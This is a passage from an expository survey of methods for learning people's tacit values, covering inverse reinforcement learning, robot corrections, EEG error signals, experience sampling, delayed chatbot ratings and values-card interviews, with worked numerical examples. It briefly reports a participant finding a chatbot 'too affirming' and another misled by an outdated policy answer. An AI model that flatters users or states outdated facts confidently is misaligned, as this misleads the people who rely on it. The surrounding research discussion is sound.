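The usual model grew out of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart and colleagues (2008). It assumes that people tend to do what is most rewarding for them, without always managing it. If $\xi$ is a trajectory, a whole sequence of actions, then

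$$P(\xi \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}}$$

The probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward $R$, and the sum in the denominator covers every trajectory the person could have chosen. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and when it is very high the person almost always picks the best one. With only two trajectories and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers fit to raters' choices between answers.

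Suppose that while his mother chops, the son can stay and talk, take over the knife, or go and watch television, and that the rewards to him are 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, he would stay on 67% of Sundays, take over on 24% and leave on 9%. The algorithm works backwards from a record of what he did on many Sundays, searching for the rewards that make this record most probable.

This method is attractive for tacit values because the son doesn't have to explain anything. A good enough record of his movements might show what his timing with the pot depends on. In practice, that depends on which features the engineer uses to describe the afternoon. The reward is commonly a weighted sum of features, such as minutes until lunch or distance walked, and the algorithm learns only the weights. If the features don't include who did the cooking, the algorithm will fit the son's behaviour using the others.

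### Physical corrections

A person who can't describe what she wants from a machine may still push it when it does something else. Many robot arms that are safe to touch treat a push as a disturbance. They give way and then return to their original path, so the person has to push again the next time. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence about the reward the robot should optimize.

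When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the bent path with those of the original and adjusts its weights $\theta$ accordingly:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \left[ \Phi(\xi_{\text{corrected}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}}) \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ lists a path's features and $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from one push.

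A robot arm carries bowls across the kitchen while a mother chops. Its path is scored on two features, its closest distance to her hands and its length, both in metres. The weights start at 0 and −1, so only path length counts, and shorter is better. The planned path is 1.0 metres long and passes 0.1 metres from her hands. She shoves the arm away, which lengthens the path to 1.2 metres and increases the closest distance to 0.3 metres. Both features have risen by 0.2, so with $\alpha = 1$ the weights become 0.2 and −0.8.

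Before the push, the robot's planned path scores −1.00 and the corrected path scores −1.20. Afterwards, they score −0.78 and −0.90. The planned path still scores higher, but by 0.12 instead of 0.20, and after two more identical pushes the corrected path will score higher.

The update has also lowered the penalty on length from 1 to 0.8, as if she liked long paths, when she only wanted the arm away from her fingers. Members of the same group addressed this in a 2018 follow-up by having the robot change only the feature that best explained each push. In the original study, ten participants with technical backgrounds corrected an arm on household tasks such as carrying a cup upright, and spent less effort on the robot that learned.

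Pushing a robot can reveal values that the person may not have known about beforehand. The mother doesn't have to predict that she would mind an arm near her carrots, because she can find out when it arrives. The robot resembles the anthropologist with the carrot in this respect, and it has the same difficulty, because a push shows which way the person wants the arm to move but not why. The mother may be protecting her fingers or her position as the cook, and the robot should behave differently in each case once she has put the knife down.

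### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that inference from behaviour has a limit that more data can't remove. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divides the explanation of what someone does into a reward and a planner, the planner being whatever process turns the reward into action. If $\pi$ stands for a person's complete behaviour in every situation, $p$ for the planner and $R$ for the reward, then

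$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees only $\pi$, and many different pairs of planner and reward produce it.

The son's Sundays have at least three explanations of this kind. He might value his mother's independence and act sensibly on it. He might want lunch as soon as possible but always choose the slowest way to get it. Or he might want nothing in particular and sit in the chair out of habit. With suitable details, all three predict the same behaviour, including on the day his mother has a fever and he cooks, so more video of him wouldn't rule any of them out.

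Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One is that he finds exactly what he does rewarding, whatever it is. Another is that he ignores rewards altogether. A realistic explanation would include a large set of goals and a long list of human biases, so it is likely to be more complicated than either.

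The proof concerns an observer who assumes nothing about people, but everyone assumes something. The son's sister knows at once that he isn't trying to get lunch and failing every time, because she already has assumptions about how people behave. Engineers have to make assumptions too. The exponential model assumes that mistakes are random, which makes repeated behaviour evidence of a preference, since a man who sits down forty Sundays in a row is unlikely to have done so by mistake each time. But the model also counts every regular mistake as a preference, so a man who always forgets to offer help looks the same as one who chooses not to.

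An engineer could instead assume that a person plans about equally well in different parts of life, and then study him on a task where the goal is obvious. If the son reliably catches his train, he is unlikely to be incompetent only in the kitchen. The engineer could also treat what the son says at the time as evidence of what he wants. Each assumption rules out some absurd explanations but can be wrong about a particular person. Behaviour alone can't confirm any of these assumptions, because the explanations they exclude fit the behaviour equally well.

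Even with a good model of mistakes, an AI can confuse constraints with values. The sum in the exponential formula runs over everything the person could have done, and the modeler has to specify those options. Suppose the kitchen has only one sharp knife and the son's back hurts when he stands. A model that counts chopping and standing among his options will treat his sitting as a choice and infer a reward for it. The same error makes a worker who can't take breaks appear to dislike them. Changing the situation might fix this, but better sensors don't. If someone left a second knife and a tall stool by the counter and he still stayed in his chair, respect for his mother would become a likelier explanation, though laziness would still be possible.

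### Faces and gaze

When a person's actions leave their goals unclear, involuntary reactions might help narrow them down. In 2020, Cui and colleagues published the EMPATHIC framework, an early attempt to learn a task from facial reactions. They filmed people watching a software agent play a simple driving game badly, and trained a neural network to relate the viewers' reactions to how good or bad each game event was. The network could then use recorded reactions to rank events and live reactions to improve the agent. It also gave useful assessments of a robot arm doing a different task.

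The network had an answer key because the game's designers had decided what each event was worth, but nobody has assigned such values to events in a kitchen. A frown over the carrots might be a reaction to the carrots, the agent, the light or an earlier remark, and some people's faces show more than others'. Gaze gives a fair idea of what someone is attending to, but not whether she likes it. It might help with the ambiguous push, because a mother who looks at her fingers as she shoves the arm away is probably not thinking about the length of its path.

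Even with better sensors, facial reactions may be good evidence about feelings and still mislead about values, particularly values that consist in holding a feeling back. The son is hungry and may well look impatient as his mother searches for the knife, but he has decided not to act on his impatience, and that decision is what he cares about. A system that learned from his face would conclude that he wants her to hurry and might offer to do the chopping.

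### Error signals from the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp through electrodes. Shortly after someone notices a mistake, including one made by a machine, these voltages change in a characteristic way. This change, called an error-related potential, is involuntary, so a robot could in principle learn from an observer who only watches.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) turned the signal into a reward for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting other objects. A neural network used two seconds of EEG to estimate the probability $p$ that the person had seen an error. The arm received a reward of $1 - p$, along with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

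They compared this arm with two others. One received only the rewards for success and penalties for collisions (a sparse reward). The other also received a hand-designed reward for staying close to a good path. In the last third of training, the arm with EEG succeeded in 39% of attempts, the one with the hand-designed reward in 54%, and the one with the sparse reward in none. The network's accuracy at detecting errors mostly ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on the person.

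The EEG behind these figures came from 12 people in an older public dataset who had watched a different robot and never saw this arm. The researchers replayed those recordings during training. The paper does not make clear how they matched a recorded brain response to what the simulated arm had just done. Nor does it report a run with shuffled brain signals, which would show whether their content mattered or whether almost any extra reward would have got the arm moving. Kim and colleagues say the arm learned to respect people's unstated preferences about how far to stay from obstacles, but they scored its paths against an expert path they had defined in advance and didn't ask anyone which paths they preferred.

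*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up later that year, used the same 12 recordings on a similar task and varied the weight given to the brain signal. With the sparse reward alone, the success rate was 0.22. Adding EEG at a weight of 0.3 raised it to 0.37, but at a weight of 0.5 it fell to 0.14. The standard deviations were between 0.32 and 0.45, larger than any difference between the settings. In the earlier experiment, the heaviest weight, 0.7, had worked best, although the reward was calculated differently. Kim and colleagues think that a heavy weight amplifies noise and makes the arm too cautious.

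*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis (Kim, 2025), presents the first experiment again, so all three works rest on the same dozen people. They make it plausible that a noisy error signal can speed up learning when other rewards are scarce. They provide almost no evidence about human values, since anyone would consider knocking over a cereal box a mistake, whatever their values.

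### Rare errors and false alarms

When errors are rare, most of the alarms from an error detector with 75% accuracy are false. Suppose a household robot takes 2,000 actions, of which 100 (5%) are errors. The detector catches 75% of the errors and stays silent on 75% of the good actions. It raises 75 alarms for errors and 475 for the 1,900 good actions, so only about 14% of its 550 alarms are real.

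In general, if $b$ is the share of actions that are errors, $s$ the sensitivity (the share of errors caught) and $c$ the specificity (the share of good actions left alone), then

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1 - c)(1 - b)}$$

If $s$ and $c$ were both 90%, the top of the range that Kim and colleagues report for most participants, only 32% of alarms would be real. This share falls as the robot makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 1%, about 3% of the 75% detector's alarms would be real.

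A robot can learn from alarms that are mostly false, provided it can repeat the action often enough. If it knocks the same box over 1,000 times, it will receive about 750 alarms, compared with 250 for 1,000 good moves, so it will learn to avoid the box. This works only if the false alarms are spread evenly. If quick movements startle people even when nothing is wrong, for example, the robot will learn to move slowly.

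Situations that reveal tacit values can seldom be repeated so many times. The sister takes over the chopping once, and her mother goes quiet. A single detection at that moment would be very weak evidence that something had gone wrong, and nobody would want to repeat the scene 999 more times to be sure.

### Cost, consent and who wears the camera

A wearable camera costs a few hundred dollars, while a laboratory EEG system like the 32-channel one used in the robot experiments can cost tens of thousands. For video, the larger expense is people's time. Li and colleagues' annotators spent 30 to 45 minutes on each clip, though the moment of decision lasted about five seconds. At that rate, the 190 human-annotated clips took between 95 and 143 hours, not counting reviews and second annotations. GPT-5.4 annotated another 1,230 clips. A model costs less than human annotators, but it will tend to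 supply the values it has already learned from text, which defeats much of the purpose of filming.

People who agree to wear a camera are not a random sample, because they must be comfortable with one on their head and have an employer and a household who will tolerate it. The mother, at eighty-three, is more likely to appear in someone else's footage than to record her own. Her son's camera would show her hands and the carrots for an hour from his side of the table, but not his own face.

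The son can consent to wearing the camera, but his consent doesn't cover his mother, who appears in the footage, or the neighbour who drops in to borrow a pan. Rezaei and colleagues obtained informed consent from their annotators, but for the people on film they relied on Ego4D's licence and on the statement that its videos contain no personally identifiable information. The Ego4D teams blurred faces in part of the footage, but anyone who knows the family might still recognize the kitchen.

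Protecting bystanders' privacy also removes evidence. Blurring the mother's face would hide that she goes quiet when her daughter takes the knife. EgoNormia used no sound, which Rezaei and colleagues list as a limitation, so it would also have missed the sharpness in the son's "Leave it, she's got it." Asking everyone for consent in advance preserves more of the record but reminds them that they are on camera.

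Recording brain signals requires a stricter form of consent than recording video. A man can decline to answer an interviewer's question, or keep his impatience with his mother to himself out of kindness, but he can't choose which of his reactions a cap that records brain signals picks up. He would need to know beforehand what the detector looks for, and to have the right to delete the recording before his mother or anyone else sees it.

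## Experience sampling and diaries

Experience sampling means asking people several times a day, as they go about their lives, what they are doing and how they are experiencing it. Health researchers call it ecological momentary assessment. The questions usually arrive by phone, so a small team can follow hundreds of people at once. People can also report things that cameras and electrodes miss. For example, if a message reached a son while his mother was looking for a knife, he could answer that he was hungry and that nobody was making him stay.

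### Prompts and questions

A researcher first has to decide when the questions will arrive. *Measuring experienced wellbeing* (Smith, Cross and colleagues, 2026) compares two New Zealand studies of social housing tenants and their neighbours. In one, a phone app sent three prompts a day for a week, at random times within the morning, afternoon and evening. In the other, researchers sent text messages at half past the hour, on a fixed schedule planned to collect answers from every part of the day. People can't prepare for a random prompt, but a fixed schedule covers the day more evenly.

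Both kinds of schedule miss most brief episodes. With three random prompts between 8 am and 9 pm, a ten-minute episode has about a 4% chance of containing one, so the moment the sister takes over the chopping would almost certainly go unrecorded. Event-triggered reports are meant to catch these episodes. The person starts a report when the event happens, or software detects it and sends the questions.

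If people have to start each report themselves, they must notice the event and remember to log it. In *Implementation of Self-Initiated Event-Contingent Ecological Momentary Assessment for Environmental Exposures* (2026), participants were supposed to log unpleasant sounds and smells. Of the 37 who used the app, 28 later said they had left out at least one, mostly because they forgot. People also notice a bad smell much more easily than their own patience, so the son would never think to report that he had stayed in his chair.

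The questions have to be short. The New Zealand app asked people to rate how happy, anxious and tired they felt from 0 to 10, and to say what they were doing and who was with them. The text messages also asked, "Do you feel respected where you are right now?" and whether the person felt at ease. The researchers developed these two questions with Māori colleagues because they thought respect and ease might be especially important to Māori tenants. Such questions come closer to tacit values than a question about happiness does. On the day her daughter takes the knife, the mother might well answer that she doesn't feel respected, though she would never bring it up herself.

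In the day reconstruction method, a less demanding variant, participants divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt during each one, so nobody has to interrupt them. Smith and colleagues point out that a full diary is still a lot of work. *Pragmatic Neuroethics* describes a lighter version for moral experiences, with one prompt a day about the past 24 hours. The researchers chose it to reduce the burden, to get accounts of whole episodes, and to respect people's sensitivity about privacy in moral matters. On Monday the son could describe the whole hour in the kitchen, which he couldn't do in a two-minute questionnaire at the table, but he would be relying on memory.

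### What momentary questions can and cannot reach

Experience sampling avoids two sources of error in ordinary surveys. People have little to remember, because the questions concern the present or the past hour. They also don't have to generalize about themselves. If a survey asked the son how patient he is with his mother, he would answer from his opinion of himself, but a researcher with forty of his momentary answers could count how often he was patient. People's overall judgments can differ considerably from their momentary reports. Among the New Zealand app users, average momentary happiness was about 1.5 points lower than average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. In the text-message study, though, the two averages were almost the same.

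The method still only works for questions the person can answer. The son can say whether he is hungry and who is with him, but he can't say how he knows when to get up for the pot, and asking him sooner doesn't help. Asking many easy questions and looking for patterns in the answers works better. If he eats at once when he is hungry and alone, but waits on Sundays when he reports the same hunger, that is good evidence that he is holding back, though the reason might be respect, habit or fear of a scene.

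### Moral events in daily life

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) used experience sampling to study moral and immoral acts in *Morality in everyday life*. They prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada at five random times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. If so, they described the event in their own words and rated their emotions. They also rated their happiness and sense of purpose. Of the 13,240 reports, 28.9% included a moral or immoral event.

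Hofmann and colleagues sorted the open descriptions using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into a few kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. About half of the events concerned care or harm. The descriptions also revealed concerns that didn't fit the theory's categories, so the researchers added honesty and self-discipline, which together accounted for about one event in six.

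People's happiness rose most when someone else had treated them well, while their sense of purpose depended more on what they had done themselves. For anyone learning values from such ratings, the acts that look worthwhile will therefore depend partly on whether the question is about happiness or purpose.

Many reports taken together can also reveal patterns that no participant states. *Moral punishment in everyday life*, a later study by Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues, found that people were less inclined to punish a wrongdoer the closer they were to that person, and more inclined the closer they were to the victim.

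The 28.9% figure may be inaccurate. People were about three times as likely to report doing a moral act as an immoral one, according to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), a news article about the study. Some of them were probably trying to look good. Atari, Mehl and colleagues add in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (2023) that asking about morality several times a day may make people look for it and report what they think the researchers want.

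Atari and colleagues looked for moral content in what people said unprompted. A phone app recorded snippets of sound from 542 people's days, and trained assistants found moral content in 4.7% of 50,961 transcribed snippets. A computer analysis found it in 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts by other people. People guessed that about a fifth of their conversations touched on morality.

These percentages are hard to compare. Hofmann and colleagues asked about a whole hour, which contains many more chances for something moral to happen than a few seconds of sound. People also do moral things without talking about them. The figures fit the idea that little of moral life appears in everyday talk and even less in posts, but they don't measure how much is missing.

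For tacit values, the 71% of reports with no moral event may matter more. The son wouldn't describe his afternoon as a moral act, so he would tick "none of the above."

### How much repeated answers are worth

Suppose 200 people each answer 30 prompts. The researcher has 6,000 answers, but they carry much less information about people in general than answers from 6,000 different people would, because a cheerful person tends to be cheerful every time. The design effect measures how much this repetition inflates the variance of an average:

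$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per person, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If $\rho$ is 0, every answer is as informative as one from a new person. If $\rho$ is 1, each person always gives the same answer, so 30 answers from one person are no more informative than one.

With $\rho = 0.4$, the design effect is $1 + 29 \times 0.4 = 12.6$. The 6,000 reports therefore carry about as much information as $6{,}000 / 12.6 \approx 476$ independent ones.

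Sending the same 200 people more prompts hardly helps. With 60 answers each, they would provide the equivalent of 488 independent reports, and more prompts could never raise that number above $200 / 0.4 = 500$. Recruiting 400 people to answer 15 prompts each would keep the number of reports at 6,000 but make them equivalent to about 909 independent ones.

The formula applies to averages across a group, not to comparisons within one person's life, such as the son's hunger on Sundays and on weekdays. In those comparisons, his lasting differences from other people cancel out, so each further answer helps. A developer who wants to know what people in general care about should therefore recruit more people, but one building an assistant for one man could reasonably keep asking him.

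### Questions fixed in advance

Fixed questions are easy to answer and count, but they limit what people can report. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes a study in which participants received seven prompts a day for a week, with direct questions about their values. Each questionnaire opened with "What have you been doing during the past 15 min?" Participants then said whether they had chosen the activity or had it imposed by someone else or by circumstances. Finally, they answered nine questions about how important various things had been to them during the activity, each based on a value from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

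The question about choice is useful because constraints can easily look like preferences in camera footage and algorithmic analysis. The nine value questions have the same weakness as those in the World Values Survey, since a son who waits and a son who grabs the knife could both rate caring for their mother highly.

An open question would let each of them explain the difference, but typing at the table takes time, and the son might write only "having lunch at Mum's". Researchers could write a better fixed question, asking whether he had left something for another person to do because it mattered to her, but only if they already suspected what the value was.

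### Missed prompts

Response rates vary widely. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* (Cook, Walker and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies with 454 participants, most of them over 50. People responded to 80% of prompts on average, but rates ranged from 54% to 92% between studies and tended to be lower where there were more questions. The researchers had trained the participants beforehand and paid them, and the device usually repeated an unanswered prompt up to five times.

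The New Zealand researchers had more trouble. Only 11% of the households they approached for the app study and 8% of the tenants they approached for the text-message study took part. App users answered an average of 8.4 of their 21 prompts, and more than a third answered five or fewer. Smith and colleagues report an average of 15.5 answers for text-message participants, although dividing the study's 539 answers by its 42 participants gives about 13.

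Text messages may be more familiar, but the app users had also agreed to wear a motion sensor and a location tracker that week, so this was not a fair test of the two formats. In the same study, people over 75 answered about four fewer prompts than the youngest adults, and Pacific participants answered about three fewer than others. This method might have recorded the mother's view, but it is likely to collect fewer answers from people like her.

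People who keep responding may also put less thought into their answers. Cook and colleagues found that answers varied less in the second half of a study and clustered more around each person's usual answer. They treat this as a sign of carelessness, which is plausible, but someone whose days are alike would produce the same pattern.

Why participants miss prompts matters more than how many they miss. Some gaps do little harm, such as those in *In the moment, out of reach* (2026), where adolescents mostly missed the 8 am prompt because they were asleep. But participants recovering from strokes in *A Novel Combination of Accelerometry and Ecological Momentary Assessment* said they had missed prompts during activities they couldn't or didn't want to interrupt. In *An ecological momentary music intervention for the reduction of acute stress*, people didn't report 14 stressful events until bedtime,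 and one reason was being in the middle of an important conversation.

The regard for his mother that keeps the son in his chair in the kitchen would also keep him from answering questions about it on his phone. Suppose a tenth of his prompts arrive while he is with her, and he answers a fifth of those and four-fifths of the rest. His overall response rate would be a respectable 74%, but less than 3% of his answers would come from his time with her. An evening diary would help because he could fill it in at home.

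### A second rating after a chatbot conversation

Developers usually ask people to judge a model's answer as soon as they have read it, before they have acted on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that asks people to judge the answer again later.

When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model run by the researchers checks whether the conversation fits one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or relationships. If it does, the user sees a pop-up with five-point scales for rating the response on qualities such as clarity, accuracy and trustworthiness. The extension then checks emails that the user opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the exchange again, with questions about whether it influenced a decision and whether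 the user would now rate the response differently. For example, someone who had asked about cheap holiday destinations might get these questions when they open a booking confirmation.

The extension records the websites visited in between, but the researchers receive this record only if the user agrees each time. Three participants wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. The people who sent the emails had no say in whether software read them.

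Eight people used BITE for two weeks. All were under 35 and most were students. The extension captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The ratings changed as follows:

| Quality rated | Raised | Lowered | Mean change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
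| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if nothing had really changed. At the usual 0.05 threshold, only the fall in trust is statistically significant.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't state whether these tests compared conversations or people, but they probably compared people, which is the sounder choice. All 29 changes in clarity were decreases. If the changes were independent and equally likely to be increases or decreases, this would happen by chance about once in 500 million tries, yet the p-value was 0.068. The usual approximate version of the test gives exactly that value when four people's averages all fall by different amounts, so the clarity result may rest on only four people.

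The result for trust is also fragile. With five independent tests, the chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck alone is about 23%. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.01. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory and interpret the numbers cautiously.

Even a real fall in trust could have several causes. Some participants had learned something new. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then found out that it had been repealed. But another said the repeated surveys had made her more aware that the chatbot was too affirming. This is reactivity, meaning that measuring people changes what they think or do. The study had no comparison group that gave second ratings after two days without any related event, which would have helped to separate the effect of consequences from the effects of time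 and repeated questions.

The study shows that such a tool can work and that some people change their ratings. Developers can't learn from it how large the change usually is, or whether first ratings are generally too generous. A larger trial would be affordable, since the study paid each participant at most $100, or about $11 per pair of ratings.

The evidence about values is even more limited, because most of the conversations were about homework, where a revised rating often means only that an answer was wrong. Delayed ratings could in principle reveal more. For example, a son who asked how to make soup faster might rate the suggestion of a food processor five out of five, then lower his rating to two after his mother went quiet at the sight of it. But BITE would ask him for the second rating when the shop's confirmation email arrived, several days before his mother saw the food processor.

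### The misalignment diary

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) used diaries to identify moments when a language model's answer conflicted with a user's values. They asked 12 researchers from various disciplines to note, over two weeks, occasions when an answer "didn't quite fit the situation". For each one, participants recorded what they had been trying to do, how the answer went wrong, how they responded at the time, and how it turned out.

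The form didn't ask participants to name a value. They did that later, in four group workshops of about three hours, where each participant presented two entries. The organizers led them from describing what had happened to explaining why it mattered and then naming the value at stake, and deliberately gave them no list of values to choose from.

Dividing the work this way suits tacit values because people can notice something is wrong before they can say why. One participant had asked for advice on handling distress among research participants. The model suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would make the study less faithful to lived experience. A researcher might never think to write down that such people should be left alone until someone recommended including them. The model's mistake exposed the norm, as the anthropologist's mistake did when she picked up the carrot.

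A diary of this kind records only the values that a model happens to violate. Many entries concerned plain errors, such as invented references, and some participants had little to complain about. The workshops also reduced particular incidents to words like "transparency" and "sustainability", which are easier to discuss but leave out much of the situation. Arzberger and colleagues recruited researchers through their own academic networks, so the participants were used to explaining themselves in writing. The study did not include a comparison workshop that relied on memory alone, so it is unclear how much the diary added.

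### Well-being as a delayed training signal

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to offer at least one optional mode that serves users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the model, and could later train on them if the measures proved valid.

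Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and would win most immediate comparisons. Hearing it for weeks could keep the user from facing the truth, and no rating of a single answer would reveal that effect.

They describe three kinds of training signal. The cheapest is to score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective, though researchers would have to check that these features predict good outcomes. A more expensive option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and to use its predictions as rewards. The most expensive is to follow people over time and compare whole conversations by their results, preferring those that led to less regret.

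Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up answers are noisy and sensitive, but reply that developers already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users would choose the mode, could override it, and would get a reason whenever the model disagreed with them.

The reply about engagement gives a good reason to measure long-term outcomes, but a much weaker reason to train on them. A person's satisfaction with life three weeks later depends on health, work, family and much else, so one conversation would usually have only a small effect on it. People who answer may also differ from those who don't. The paper reports no experiment showing that a model trained this way would serve people better.

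Well-being ratings can also mislead about values, much as the son's impatient face can. If he were asked how happy he was at that moment, his hungry wait would lower his rating of the afternoon, but it would probably not affect his answer to a general question about his life. His mother's well-being depends on the wait too. Anderson and colleagues want training to include limits on harm to other people, but she doesn't use a chatbot, so nobody would send her the follow-up questions.

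## Interviews that start from particular episodes

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares the main questions but, unlike in a phone questionnaire, improvises follow-ups based on the answers. The two people can therefore arrive at a value that neither could have named at the start. The interviewer also influences the answers much more than a researcher who collects ratings from 0 to 10.

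### Why people answer with slogans

If an interviewer asked the son what he values, he would probably say "family". The question is general, so he would look for a word broad enough to cover his whole life and find one that other people use. The answer would be true, but his sister would give it too. When asked general questions about politics, people often answer with a slogan, which mainly shows whose side they are on.

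*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives examples of rules that members of the public proposed for a chatbot in an online exercise, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Few people would object to these rules, but they wouldn't help a developer choose between two answers.

Interviewers avoid this problem by asking about a particular occasion. The son can't reply "family" when someone asks what he did while his mother was looking for the knife. Klingefjord and colleagues add that such answers are harder to fake, because people learn what to look out for in a situation by acting on a value many times. Repeating a phrase from a speech wouldn't be enough, though a good storyteller could probably still fake an answer.

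### Laddering, hard choices and contrasts

Laddering, a technique from psychology and market research, starts from a concrete preference and keeps asking why it matters. Suppose a son says he would rather wait than help his mother with the chopping. Asked why that matters to him, he says she likes doing it herself. Asked why that matters, he says it's the one task nobody has taken over from her yet. Asked once more, he says she's his mum. The third answer comes down to "family", which leaves out the detail in the first two, so the interviewer needs to keep all three.

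In the critical decision method, interviewers ask mostly about what people noticed. Gary Klein and colleagues developed the method in the 1980s to study people such as fire commanders, who made good decisions under pressure but had trouble explaining how. The person first tells the story of one difficult decision without interruption. The interviewer then goes back over it to establish a timeline and find the points where things could have gone differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person saw and heard, what they expected to happen and what else they considered. The interviewer finishes with hypothetical questions, such as what a beginner would have done.

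Asking about a particular episode suits knowledge that is hard to put into words. The son may not know why he sat down again, but he might remember that his mother had only opened the first drawer and didn't seem bothered yet. Choosing the episode is harder with him than with fire commanders, who remember their hardest fires, because he doesn't think he made a decision at all. The interviewer may have to find the moment through another method, for example in the ethnographer's note that he half rose from his chair.

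In a contrast question, the interviewer changes one detail of an episode and asks what would have felt wrong. This relies on people often finding it easier to object to something than to state a rule, as the South Asian workshop participants did with generated images.

An interview with the son might go like this. "What would have felt wrong while she was looking for the knife?" the interviewer asks. "Taking over, I suppose." "Would it have been wrong to find it for her?" "Not if she'd asked." "And if she hadn't?" "Then it's like I'm saying she can't find things in her own kitchen." "But you carried the pot without being asked." "That's different. It'd be heavy for anybody."

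In his last answer, he draws a distinction that he has never stated before. He helps with jobs that anyone might want help with, and holds back where helping would suggest that his mother is getting old. The interviewer elicited this by pointing out an apparent inconsistency, but the son may have thought of it on the spot to avoid looking inconsistent. Asking whether he would open a stiff jar for her would test whether he can apply the distinction consistently, though only watching him would show whether he acts on it.

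### Values as things to pay attention to

Klingefjord and colleagues propose Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews each participant to help them describe a value. Participants then judge which values are wiser than others.

The method relies on Klingefjord and colleagues' unusual definition of a value as a set of criteria that a person often uses together in similar choices. They call the criteria that people attend to when choosing "attentional policies", and they count towards a value only those that are part of what the person cares about, not those that are merely useful. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for a place that is open and is intimate enough for a real conversation. Intimacy counts because it is part of what the person cares about in the friendship, but being open is merely useful.

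A "values card" gives the set a title and a short summary. Under this scheme, "honesty" becomes several values. One person who cares about it watches for doubts about the evidence behind a claim, while another watches for physical unease at their own words.

A card for the son might list moments when his mother hesitates but hasn't asked for help, and jobs that would be hard for anybody. An assistant could check a suggestion against that list, which it couldn't do with "respect for parents". With this format, the son also only has to say what he looks out for, not explain why he acts as he does.

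### The chatbot interview

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a platform for paid online research, and matched them to the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

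GPT-4 conducted the interviews with instructions from the researchers. It asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and usually began with what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protected, much like a step in laddering. It could also ask for a time when the participant had lived by the value. If no story came to mind, it could ask about a person they admired and what that person would notice. It was supposed to check that the criteria mattered in themselves before drafting a card.

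By the researchers' count, 97% of participants arrived at a card. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes, much less than it usually takes to reconstruct a single decision with the critical decision method. Speed is a large part of the process's appeal, though studies with AI interviewers have since used far longer conversations.

Before showing participants the card from their own interview, the software looked for an existing card with a similar list, and GPT-4 judged whether the two expressed the same value. If they did, the participant saw the existing card instead and said how well it fitted. This merging left 85 distinct values. When the researchers checked afterwards, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

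### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues compare values by wisdom rather than popularity, because ranking them by popularity would ignore what people learn from experience. They call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This could happen because the first clarifies what the second was really about, or balances it with something else that matters.

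GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. In the homework case, participants approved of a move from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, because both aim at a child's sense of achievement and igniting curiosity serves that aim better. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because a person who moved between those would just care about something else.

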